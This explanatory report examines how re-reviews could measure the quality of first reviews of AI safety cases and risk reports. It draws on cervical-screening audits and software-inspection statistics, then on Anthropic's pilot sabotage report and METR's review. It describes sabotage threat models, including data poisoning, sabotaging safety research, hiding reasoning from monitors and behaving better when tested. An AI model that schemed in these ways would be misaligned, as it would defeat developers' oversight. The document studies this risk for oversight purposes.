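# Re-reviewing samples of AI safety documents to check the quality of the first review

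## What a safety case is, who reviews it, and why the review may need checking

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in dangerous industries have written safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have recently begun to write safety cases and similar documents about their own models. Colleagues inside the company, and sometimes outside specialists, then review these documents. In other industries, a regulator also reviews safety cases.

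Most readers have little means of telling whether the reviewers did the job well, so they have to take the reviewers' word. One remedy is to have someone independent of the first reviewers review a sample of the documents again (a re-review) and compare the two sets of findings. Several older industries have tried some form of this. The question is whether a regulator or other third party could use re-reviews of AI safety documents to measure how good the first reviews were, and how far the answer depends on who employs and pays the reviewers.

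### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence includes test results and expert consultations. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and how much further training it may get before the developer must write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

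Google DeepMind's published case about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a compact example. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise it roughly as follows. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Two sub-claims support it:

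1. To cause severe harm this way, an AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a grasp of what it is and what setting it is running in).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The developer supports the first sub-claim with earlier literature and its own threat analysis. It supports the second with the model's results on test tasks that stand in for the real abilities. The logic is sound because if harm needs both abilities and one is missing, the harm cannot happen.

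An objection to the first sub-claim would still make the argument fail. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If one bad change through a trusted channel can do that much damage without anyone hiding anything, an AI might not need exceptional stealth either, and the top claim no longer follows even if every test result is correct. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and much of a reviewer's work is looking for defeaters.

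### Neighbouring documents

A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing risk, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Some outside reviews address only the first requirement. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes compliance reviews, in which an external party assesses whether a company is following its own framework.

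A system card comes out with a new model and describes its abilities and its behaviour in tests. Risk reports overlap with system cards but come out at regular intervals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally, estimates the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. A risk report can therefore conclude that a risk is considerable but worth taking, while a safety case has to argue that the risk is acceptable in the first place. "Safety document" here means any text in which a developer defends the safety of a system.

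Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In older industries, the case develops alongside the system, from early design to decommissioning. AI developers mostly wait until the model exists and then argue that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. They use the term "paper safety" for a case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone already wanted to believe, which a lax review does nothing to prevent.

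### Who checks the document, what they see and who pays them

The people who write a safety case work for the developer, know the system best and can see nearly everything about it. But the company that pays them wants to release its product, and Barrett and colleagues say a self-written case needs outside review because of confirmation bias and conflicted incentives.

Colleagues who did not write the document review it next. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, its member companies typically have internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and other staff look for gaps in it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then approve it and pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At least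 200 employees get the final report without redactions. Internal reviewers have little trouble getting access, but sharing an employer with the authors is a problem.

An outside reviewer sees what the developer chooses to share, which can be a lot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, five passages it withheld from the public, a draft of its internal team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Donors fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, another evaluator, instead generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

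This outside review is often absent. Anthropic has committed to it only when a report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. The trust may also ask for an outside review, but the commentator Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

Another option is industry peer review, in which a rival developer would supply and pay the reviewer. The reviewer would probably have the right skills. But the reviewed company would hesitate to show its secrets to a competitor, and both firms would know that their roles might be reversed next year.

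Finally, a regulator can review the safety case. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a facility, and the law may let it demand documents that a company would never volunteer. Taxes or compulsory industry fees fund the work. Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators usually know less than developers, and that case-by-case judgement leaves room for undue favours. They add that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a regulator is reviewing properly, and suggest auditing regulators as one remedy.

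### What a clean review can mean

When a reviewer reports no serious problem in a safety document, the document may be sound. The reviewer may also have been careless, lacked the skill to see a fault, lacked access to the evidence that would have exposed it, or seen it and chosen not to report it. The published review can look the same in all these cases.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a light audit in which three weeks of testing through a programming interface turned up no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They acknowledge that an audit at this level cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, gaps between a company's documents and its practice, or anything the company deliberately conceals.

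A re-review could help to tell the explanations apart, because each predicts a different result. The organiser picks reviewed documents at random, since documents picked on suspicion cannot represent the rest. A second reviewer, who does not know what the first one found, starts with exactly the same papers. The second reviewer then gets further material and may repeat some of the tests (re-performance).

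| Why the first review was clean | What the re-review would tend to find |
|---|---|
| The document is sound | Nothing serious, even with fuller access |
| The reviewer was careless | Faults visible in the original papers, scattered across topics, some of a kind the same reviewer has caught elsewhere |
| The reviewer lacked skill | Faults visible in the original papers, bunched in one technical area |
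| The reviewer lacked access | Nothing in the original papers, but faults once more material arrives |
| The reviewer was unwilling to object | Faults that appear in the first reviewer's working notes and are missing from the published review |

These are tendencies, and they need numbers to support them. Nobody can tell from a single document whether faults are scattered or bunched. Two reviewers with the same training may miss the same faults, so a second clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. The last row depends on the first reviewer having kept proper notes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to verify the results.

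Unequal access can also mislead in the other direction. In its review of the sabotage report, METR dropped one objection and softened another after Anthropic supplied information privately. A second reviewer without that information might well raise the same objections again, and someone naively comparing the two reviews would then wrongly conclude that METR had missed them.

### Independence and conflicts of interest

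A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. It is financially independent if it loses no money by reporting a harsh finding. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and they oppose fees that depend on the result. They would also limit the share of an audit firm's income that comes from any one client. Other professions typically set that limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, which may be unrealistic in a field with so few clients. Even under these rules, an auditor might fear losing future work or access if its report is unfavourable.

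An evaluator's dependence on developers for access is harder to remove than its dependence on their fees, because donations can replace the fees but the evaluator still needs access to the models. Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of it, but the companies it evaluates may still be its customers. METR has no such customers, and it no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers, which it once did within limits. However, it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and METR's Elizabeth Barnes (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*) listed this access among the reasons the group is "not immune from conflicting incentives".

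Organisational independence concerns who the reviewer answers to. An internal audit team may work quite separately from the people who build products, but both answer to the same leadership, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider such a team independent enough on its own. Personal independence concerns the reviewer's own ties to the company. Anthropic rules out external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household relationship with anyone there, and it applies the same test to their superiors. Strict rules like these shrink an already small pool of reviewers, since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

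Reviewers also need freedom to choose their methods and publish what they find. A reviewer who may only repeat the company's chosen tests will not discover what those tests leave out. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share findings outside the companies. The terms have since improved, and Anthropic now lets its external reviewers publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company handled the review.

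The Association for Information Systems (2026), a scholarly body, asks its members to be open about "either real or perceived conflicts of interest". A conflict is real when the reviewer stands to gain or lose by the finding, as a lead auditor with shares in the developer does, whether or not this affects the reviewer's judgement. A conflict is only perceived when outsiders could reasonably suspect such a stake but there is none, as may be the case with a former employee who has sold every share. Public registers of interests help outsiders tell the two apart, but they cannot show whether a real conflict affected the review. Re-reviews might provide evidence of this. If reviewers with a stake miss more faults than disinterested reviewers do in comparable documents, the stake is probably part of the reason.

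### Why AI is a hard setting

There are few documents to sample, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI and a developer on Anthropic's schedule publishes two to four risk reports a year. A re-review is also expensive if it repeats the testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their lightest grade of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

Much of the evidence is secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Each re-reviewer is another party the developer must trust with such material. The evidence developers do disclose is mostly their own account. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the new risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

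The systems also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The rules change too. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its scaling policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. A re-reviewer working six months after the first review has to establish what the model, its safeguards and the policy were at the time, or else will fault the first reviewer for not foreseeing later changes.

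## How a second review is turned into a measure of the first

Suppose a regulator has 20 reviewed safety documents and enough money to re-review five. It wants to calculate the first review's detection rate, which is the share of the serious faults found in the re-review that the first review had also found. A mistake at almost any stage can change that rate, and nobody looking at the final figure would notice.

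Much of the practical experience with re-review comes from medical laboratories that screen cervical smears. A screener examines a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages, and someone else can later examine the same slide. The same steps apply to safety documents, although these are longer and leave more room for disagreement.

### From a list of documents to a score

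The regulator first lists every review from the period itself, because developers who supplied the list could leave off reviews that went badly. It then draws five documents at random. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, applies the same rule of random selection to cervical smears. A review focused on high-risk cases can expose a weak screener, but only random re-screening gives a laboratory's error rate or allows a fair comparison between laboratories.

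The regulator also needs the power to obtain every document it samples. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, describe a Polish audit of slides that laboratories had called normal, from women who then developed cervical cancer. Some laboratories had lawfully destroyed their slides, one refused to send any, and some slides were excluded, so the team could analyse only 374 of 613. The missing slides came from patients similar to those whose slides were analysed, which is reassuring, but a firm that is allowed to withhold documents can hold back its worst one.

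Before the re-review begins, the organiser saves a dated copy of the first review's report and working notes. Without that copy, a first reviewer could add a forgotten objection after the document was sampled. The first reviewers should not know in advance which documents the regulator will draw, or they will take more care over those.

The re-reviewer then gets the same evidence the first reviewer had and roughly the same amount of time. CDC wants re-screeners to examine a slide as an ordinary screener would, because an exhaustive search does not replicate routine work. A re-reviewer with three months to check a three-week review will probably find more faults, but much of the difference will be due to the extra time.

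The re-review should also be blind, because someone who has read the first report tends to look in the same places as the first reviewer and to check less carefully where that reviewer found nothing. Macios and colleagues mixed their 374 suspect slides with 866 randomly drawn control slides and did not tell the three experts which were which. But the experts knew the subject of the study. Of the 830 control slides that laboratories had first read as normal, at least two of the three experts called 198 abnormal, or 24 percent. Macios and colleagues suspect that the experts called more slides abnormal because they expected to find many mistakes.

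Someone who wrote neither review should decide which findings describe the same fault, using rules agreed beforehand. For example, one reviewer may write that the tests were too short, and the other that the results put no upper limit on what the model can do. These could be one objection or two. If the organiser has only the totals, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a way to estimate from those, but it needs data from several inspected items and should give less precise results.

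Disputes must then be settled, because when only one reviewer reports a fault, either the other missed it or there was no fault. In *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, a laboratory re-screened 3,097 slides and disagreed with the first reading on 29. Only seven of the 29 were errors by the first reader, and two were errors by the re-screener. Counting every disagreement against the first reader would have overstated that reader's errors about fourfold. The Polish audit settled disputes by majority, but this left 32 of the 374 suspect slides without a verdict.

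Finally, the organiser computes the score with a formula chosen in advance. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists published error rates from under 1 percent to 93 percent, partly because researchers used different denominators. Yobs and colleagues re-screened 19,474 slides that laboratories had called negative and found that 2 percent were abnormal. Those missed slides were 30 percent of all the abnormal slides, including the ones the laboratories had caught. Medicare's disparity rate for hospital inspections uses a third denominator, all the facilities it re-inspected.

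### Reading again, testing again, watching and planting faults

Re-reading the file can expose a gap in the argument or a claim without evidence. This takes little effort, but it relies on the record being accurate. If the developer ran a test badly but wrote it up neatly, the write-up may hide the problem from both reviewers.

Re-performance avoids this by repeating the test. Smears suit it well because the slide stays the same and a second look takes minutes. A frontier model is harder to retest because the re-reviewer needs the same version with the same safeguards. Even then, a different result may come from randomness in the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible, which would reduce the work of re-performance.

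Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. If the re-review works at a higher level than the first review did, the organiser should compare the two only on what both could have checked, and report the deeper findings separately.

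An observer who sits in on the first review can see things that are never recorded in the file, such as a reviewer dropping a question because the developer's staff were getting impatient. But people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. The observer also hears the findings as they emerge, and so cannot give a blind second opinion.

The organiser can also plant faults in a document and count how many the reviewer finds. Mills proposed this for computer programs in 1972, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). If a tester finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, the tester's detection rate is 80 percent, and the program probably had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real faults originally. The software engineer Musa and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to invent faults that resemble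 natural ones, and that planted faults are much easier to find. A reviewer's score on them is therefore likely to be too high. In a safety document, the organiser would need the developer's help to make a planted fault believable, and would have to remove it before anyone relied on the text.

### What five or ten documents can tell

Suppose the first reviewer missed a serious fault in 4 of the regulator's 20 documents. Of the 15,504 ways to choose 5 documents from the 20, 4,368 include none of those four. The regulator therefore has a 28 percent chance of drawing only good reviews, and a 72 percent chance of exposing at least one bad review if the re-reviewer catches every fault. If the re-reviewer catches only half the faults, the chance of exposing a bad review falls to 43 percent.

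Finding no missed faults in a small sample doesn't show that the first reviewer's miss rate is low. Suppose a regulator re-reviews 10 randomly chosen documents and finds no missed faults. If the first reviewer misses a serious fault in a share *p* of documents, the chance of 10 clean results is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the regulator can rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent. Ruling out miss rates above 5 percent would take 59 clean re-reviews.

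The calculation treats the 10 documents as a sample of everything the reviewer does, including future work. If the regulator cares only about the 20 documents on its list, 10 clean results are stronger evidence, because half the list has been checked. If four of the 20 reviews were bad, a random sample of 10 would miss all four just over 4 percent of the time, so the regulator can be fairly confident that at most three are bad.

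Five developers on Anthropic's schedule would together publish only 10 to 20 risk reports a year, so 59 re-reviews are not realistic. An AI programme may therefore have to count findings instead of documents. If five re-reviews each find 12 serious faults, the programme can check whether the first reviewer found each of those 60 faults.

Those 60 findings carry less information than 60 independent observations, because a reviewer who was rushed or lacked the expertise for one document will have missed several faults in it. The standard correction divides the number of findings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of findings per document and *ρ* measures how strongly the outcomes within a document are correlated. With *m* = 12 and a modest *ρ* of 0.2, the 60 findings carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Counting findings also gives every fault equal weight, so a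 reviewer who finds 19 of 20 faults has a detection rate of 95 percent even if the missing one is the fault that makes the system dangerous.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Both reviewers may have missed some of the same faults, and we can estimate how many from the overlap between the faults each one found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then later catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

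Say reviewer A finds 12 faults and reviewer B finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. B's 10 faults serve as a test for A. A found 6 of them, so A's detection rate is about 6/10, or 60 percent. If A's 12 faults are 60 percent of all the faults in the document, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. In general:

total ≈ (faults A found × faults B found) ÷ faults both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so both missed about 4 of the estimated 20. These figures are rough, because finding six out of ten faults is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

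The formula assumes that the document doesn't change between the two reviews, which is easy to arrange, and that the reviewers work independently. It also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true.

In 1973, Basin replaced Mills's planted software faults with a second tester. In 1992, Eick and colleagues applied the idea to inspections, in which several people search a design document separately before they meet. They had no document with a known number of faults to test the estimates against, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates felt right. The inspectors said yes, but this is weak evidence because people can't sense the faults they have overlooked.

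Briand and colleagues ran a better test using requirements documents, which set out what a piece of software must do. The documents came from experiments at a NASA centre where professional developers had searched them for faults. The number of faults in each document was known from other work. For example, a 17-page specification for a cash machine had 29. They formed every possible group of two inspectors, three inspectors and so on, ran the formulas on each group's findings, and compared the estimates with the known totals.

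The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and with three the best version was typically off by more than 27 percent. With four or more, the best versions, which allow some faults to be harder to find than others, had a median error of 5 to 16 percent. With two inspectors, the usual estimators that allow for differences between faults or between inspectors did even worse than the simplest one.

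A re-review normally involves just two reviewers, and capture-recapture performed worst with so few, so the regulator should treat the estimated total as a likely minimum. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to scaling up new estimates by the amount that past ones fell short, and the data confirmed those limits. The method works better with many reviewers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses it to predict how many bugs a program contains from the reports of large numbers of online testers.

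### When both reviewers find the same easy faults

The estimates come out low mainly because faults differ in difficulty. Take a document with 10 easy faults, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 10 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. The reviewers work independently and are equally good. On average, they find:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
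| In the document | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by A | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Found by B | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

A has found 10 of the 20 faults, or 50 percent. But those 10 include 8.2 of the 10 that B found, so A's detection rate in the re-review comes out at 82 percent. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12 faults. The two reviewers have found nearly 12 between them, so about eight of the 20 remain undetected, even though the estimate makes the document look almost fully checked.

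Nobody in this example has been careless or dishonest. In AI safety documents, the hard-to-find faults might be those that take unusual expertise to spot, or that show up only in material the developer withheld from both reviewers. A commercial interest can have the same effect. If A and B both hope for more work from the developer, both may leave out the objection it would most dislike, and their agreement will raise A's score. A re-reviewer with different training and a different source of income is less likely to miss or leave out the same faults as A.

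One statistical remedy is to sort the faults by difficulty and estimate each group separately. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, proposed a correction of this kind that groups faults by how many inspectors found them, and reported that it improved the estimates. However, the inspectors were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, which are very different from flaws in a safety argument. With the averages in the table, sorting would give the correct total for each group, since 9 × 9 ÷ 8.1 and 1 × 1 ÷ 0.1 both equal 10. But in any single pair of reviews, A and B have a 90 percent chance of finding no hard fault in common, in which case the formula divides by zero.

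### False alarms, severity and agreement beyond chance

Mistakes by the re-reviewer have the opposite effect and lower A's score. If 3 of B's 10 findings are not real faults, and A had not reported them, A found 6 of the 7 real faults B reported, and the detection rate is 86 percent instead of 60. Poor matching also makes A look worse. If the organiser does not notice that two pairs of findings each describe the same fault, the overlap drops from 6 to 4, A's apparent detection rate falls to 40 percent and the estimated total rises from 20 to 30. A re-reviewer from a rival company might be tempted to raise doubtful objections, so someone with no stake in either firm should confirm B's findings before they count against A.

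The organiser also has to decide how serious a fault must be to count. For smears, CDC distinguishes between definite abnormalities and cells of uncertain significance. A laboratory checking its own work may count a missed uncertain slide as an error, but an outside inspector should not. In a study in CDC's appendix, Slagel and colleagues re-screened 435 slides from high-risk patients and found an error rate of 9.4 percent for definite abnormalities, or 25 percent with uncertain ones included. Two programmes with different severity scales could therefore rank the same reviewers differently. If B may decide which faults were serious after the comparison, B can raise or lower A's error rate by choosing what to count.

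Sometimes both reviewers work through a fixed list, for example by marking each of 100 claims in a safety case as sound or faulty. They can then report how often they agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when faults are rare. Suppose each reviewer marks 10 claims as faulty, and 4 of these are the same. They agree on those 4 and on 84 sound claims, which makes 88 percent. Two people who marked 10 claims each at random would already agree on about 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes this agreement by chance:

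κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts in the Polish audit, each with over 30 years' experience, reached 0.27 on the suspect slides and 0.14 on the controls.

Kappa cannot replace a detection rate. It is the same whichever reviewer was right, and it depends on how common faults are. Two independent reviewers who each judge 90 percent of sound claims and 90 percent of faulty claims correctly will have a kappa of about 0.64 if half the claims are faulty, but only 0.25 if one in twenty is. When reviewers search freely for faults, there is no list of items that both passed as sound, so kappa cannot be calculated.

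### The ten percent rule for cervical smears

US federal regulations (eCFR) require every laboratory to re-screen at least 10 percent of the cervical smear cases that its screeners called negative. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener re-screens them before the laboratory reports the results, and the laboratory records both readings. This catches some errors before they reach a patient, but it is much worse at identifying poor screeners.

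In an example from CDC, a laboratory screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal ones, then re-screens the other 980 and finds 5 more. The first screening missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, an error rate of 20 percent, and CDC thinks anything higher may need investigating. If the laboratory re-screened only 98 of the 980, the sample would contain an average of 0.5 missed slides, and there would be a 59 percent chance that it contained none. Even a screener who missed 10 of the 25 would have a 35 percent chance of a sample with no missed slides.

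So far this assumes that the re-screener catches every abnormal slide in the sample. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which re-screening caught only 30 percent of missed slides, even when slightly unusual cells counted as abnormal. At stricter thresholds it caught none. With a 30 percent catch rate, the screener who misses 10 slides out of 25 has a 74 percent chance of none of those misses being found.

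Weak re-screening also inflates the laboratory's score, because abnormal slides that both screenings miss are left out of the total. Most US laboratories reported that their screeners caught well over 95 percent of abnormal slides, according to Renshaw and colleagues, whereas the figure in large blinded studies was around 80 percent. If screeners find 80 of 100 abnormal slides, and a re-screen of everything else finds 6 of the other 20, the laboratory will calculate its detection rate as 80 out of 86, or 93 percent.

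Some laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom avoid this problem by doing the quick check first. At McGill University's hospitals in Montreal, screeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 slides, and a different person then screened each slide fully without knowing the result. Because the quick check included the abnormal slides, the laboratory could see how many of them it caught and correct for those it missed. For example, if the quick check catches half of the known abnormal slides, each abnormal slide it catches that the full screener missed probably represents two such misses. The corrected detection rate for full screening was 85 percent in one eight-month period and 88 percent in the next, and individual screeners ranged from 64 to 100 percent. Some of that spread may be luck, because the least busy screener handled only 281 slides, of which perhaps nine were abnormal.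 The correction also assumes that the slides the full screener missed were no harder to catch in the quick check than other abnormal slides, so the corrected rate can still be too high.

An outside reviewer with no reason to flatter the first reviewer may still find no errors if the sample is small. CDC describes a government contractor that inspected laboratories and re-screened at least 0.1 percent of their yearly slides, with a minimum of 100. In a laboratory like CDC's example, with 5 missed slides per 1,000, a sample of 100 would contain no missed slides about 60 percent of the time.

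PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, gives a more favorable assessment of the 10 percent rule, calling the re-screening error rate an effective tool for monitoring quality over time. That may be true for a whole laboratory. If a laboratory handles 50,000 slides a year and has misses at the rate in CDC's example, its 10 percent sample would include about 25 missed slides. Re-screening might catch seven or eight of them, enough to notice a sharp decline in quality. With a dozen screeners, though, the laboratory would find an average of less than one error per screener each year.

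The Welsh screening programme instead gave a second look of about a minute to every slide that the first screener had called normal or inadequate, because earlier research had found this at least as good at preventing misses as fully re-screening 10 percent. *Technological advances*, a review of the programme, reports that at least two laboratories also slipped in slides known to be abnormal to test whether the second reviewers would catch them.

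## The first outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a risk report about its Claude models with two reviews of it, one by its own staff and one by METR. Comparing the two provides only a limited check on the first, because METR read a draft of the internal review before finishing its own review.

### The pilot report and its internal review

Anthropic (2025) examined what it calls sabotage risk: the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1 was very low but not completely negligible. The argument relied on three claims about Opus 4:

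1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then assessed nine ways a model might do harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models or sabotaging safety research. For each, it estimated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of bad motives and the company's monitoring. It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets, though it considered this harm the furthest removed from catastrophe.

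Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required such a document, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice. A harsh review would therefore have been embarrassing but would not have delayed a product. Reviewers may be less frank when a harsh review would cause a delay.

The internal reviewers were Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team's head says in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, that the company's scaling policy requires internal review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk from the side that wrote the report, the internal reviewers had the same information as the authors, checked the facts, analyzed many of the results themselves and wrote a critique.

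### What METR saw and what it took on trust

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft risk report, with and without the proposed redactions. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. METR also received the draft internal review, samples from the model's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below the threshold. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on October 28, ten weeks after the work began.

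METR could not check everything itself, so it sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that METR knew of every tool that would make the model much more capable. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one employee and found no substantial inconsistency. METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates mattered because part of Anthropic's case was that the new model resembled its predecessors.

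Anthropic withheld text from the public version to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. It marked each cut and asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were justified. METR thought they were, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the withheld evidence about differences between models. Anthropic then added some of that evidence.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic also read METR's review before publication and changed nothing. METR called this check reasonable given how sensitive the material was, and said the check had not affected the review's conclusions or tone. However, only an informal understanding limited Anthropic to looking for leaks.

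### Comparing the internal and outside reviews

Both reviews endorsed Anthropic's conclusion. METR rated 16 claims from the report, agreed with 14, and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were about hiding reasoning and dangerous goals. Their agreement with the conclusion is weak evidence about either reviewer's skill, because Opus 4 made frequent, obvious mistakes and most competent reviewers would probably have judged the risk low.

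The objections are more informative. METR raised three that it considered significant:

- The model might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without ever spelling them out in its written reasoning.
- It might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual, which would undermine the alignment tests.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Some might be within reach of current models if the company took no precautions.

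Bowman and colleagues report that the internal reviewers also doubted parts of the argument and evidence and disagreed with some of the framing. But counting the objections that appear in both reviews would not give the internal review's detection rate. METR had the internal reviewers' draft from near the start, so it may have taken some shared objections from the draft rather than finding them independently. Any objections it took would inflate the rate.

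The internal reviewers seem to have missed at least one fault. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on this text to catch bad intentions. This works only if training has not taught the model to keep such intentions out of the text. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions deceiving someone, the model may learn to stop mentioning the deception but still deceive.

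Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Staff had misunderstood one another about the training, and this became clear only because METR asked. Anthropic then revised sections of the report.

The internal reviewers were asked to check the facts and had access to the same information as the authors, yet the mistake remained until METR, an outside reviewer, asked about it. Perhaps the internal reviewers shared their colleagues' understanding of how the company trained its models and saw no reason to question it.

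A blind re-review would have required only a few changes. Anthropic could have withheld the internal review from METR until METR had submitted a first list of objections, and given both teams the same frozen draft. Instead, Anthropic revised the report with both teams over several rounds, so neither review describes the report as either team first read it. A blind re-review would have made the quality of the first review easier to measure, but it would have made the report somewhat worse, because the back-and-forth exposed the mistake about training.

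### Keeping the first version

METR published only the final version of its 2025 review, which had three significant and nine minor objections. An earlier version had six significant and 17 minor ones, but readers cannot see which of those Anthropic answered.

METR changed this in 2026. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, it published a review of the report it first received, a review of the revised report, and a list of the objections it had dropped between the two. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review. It did the same for its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Re-reviewers can therefore compare their findings with what METR originally wrote.

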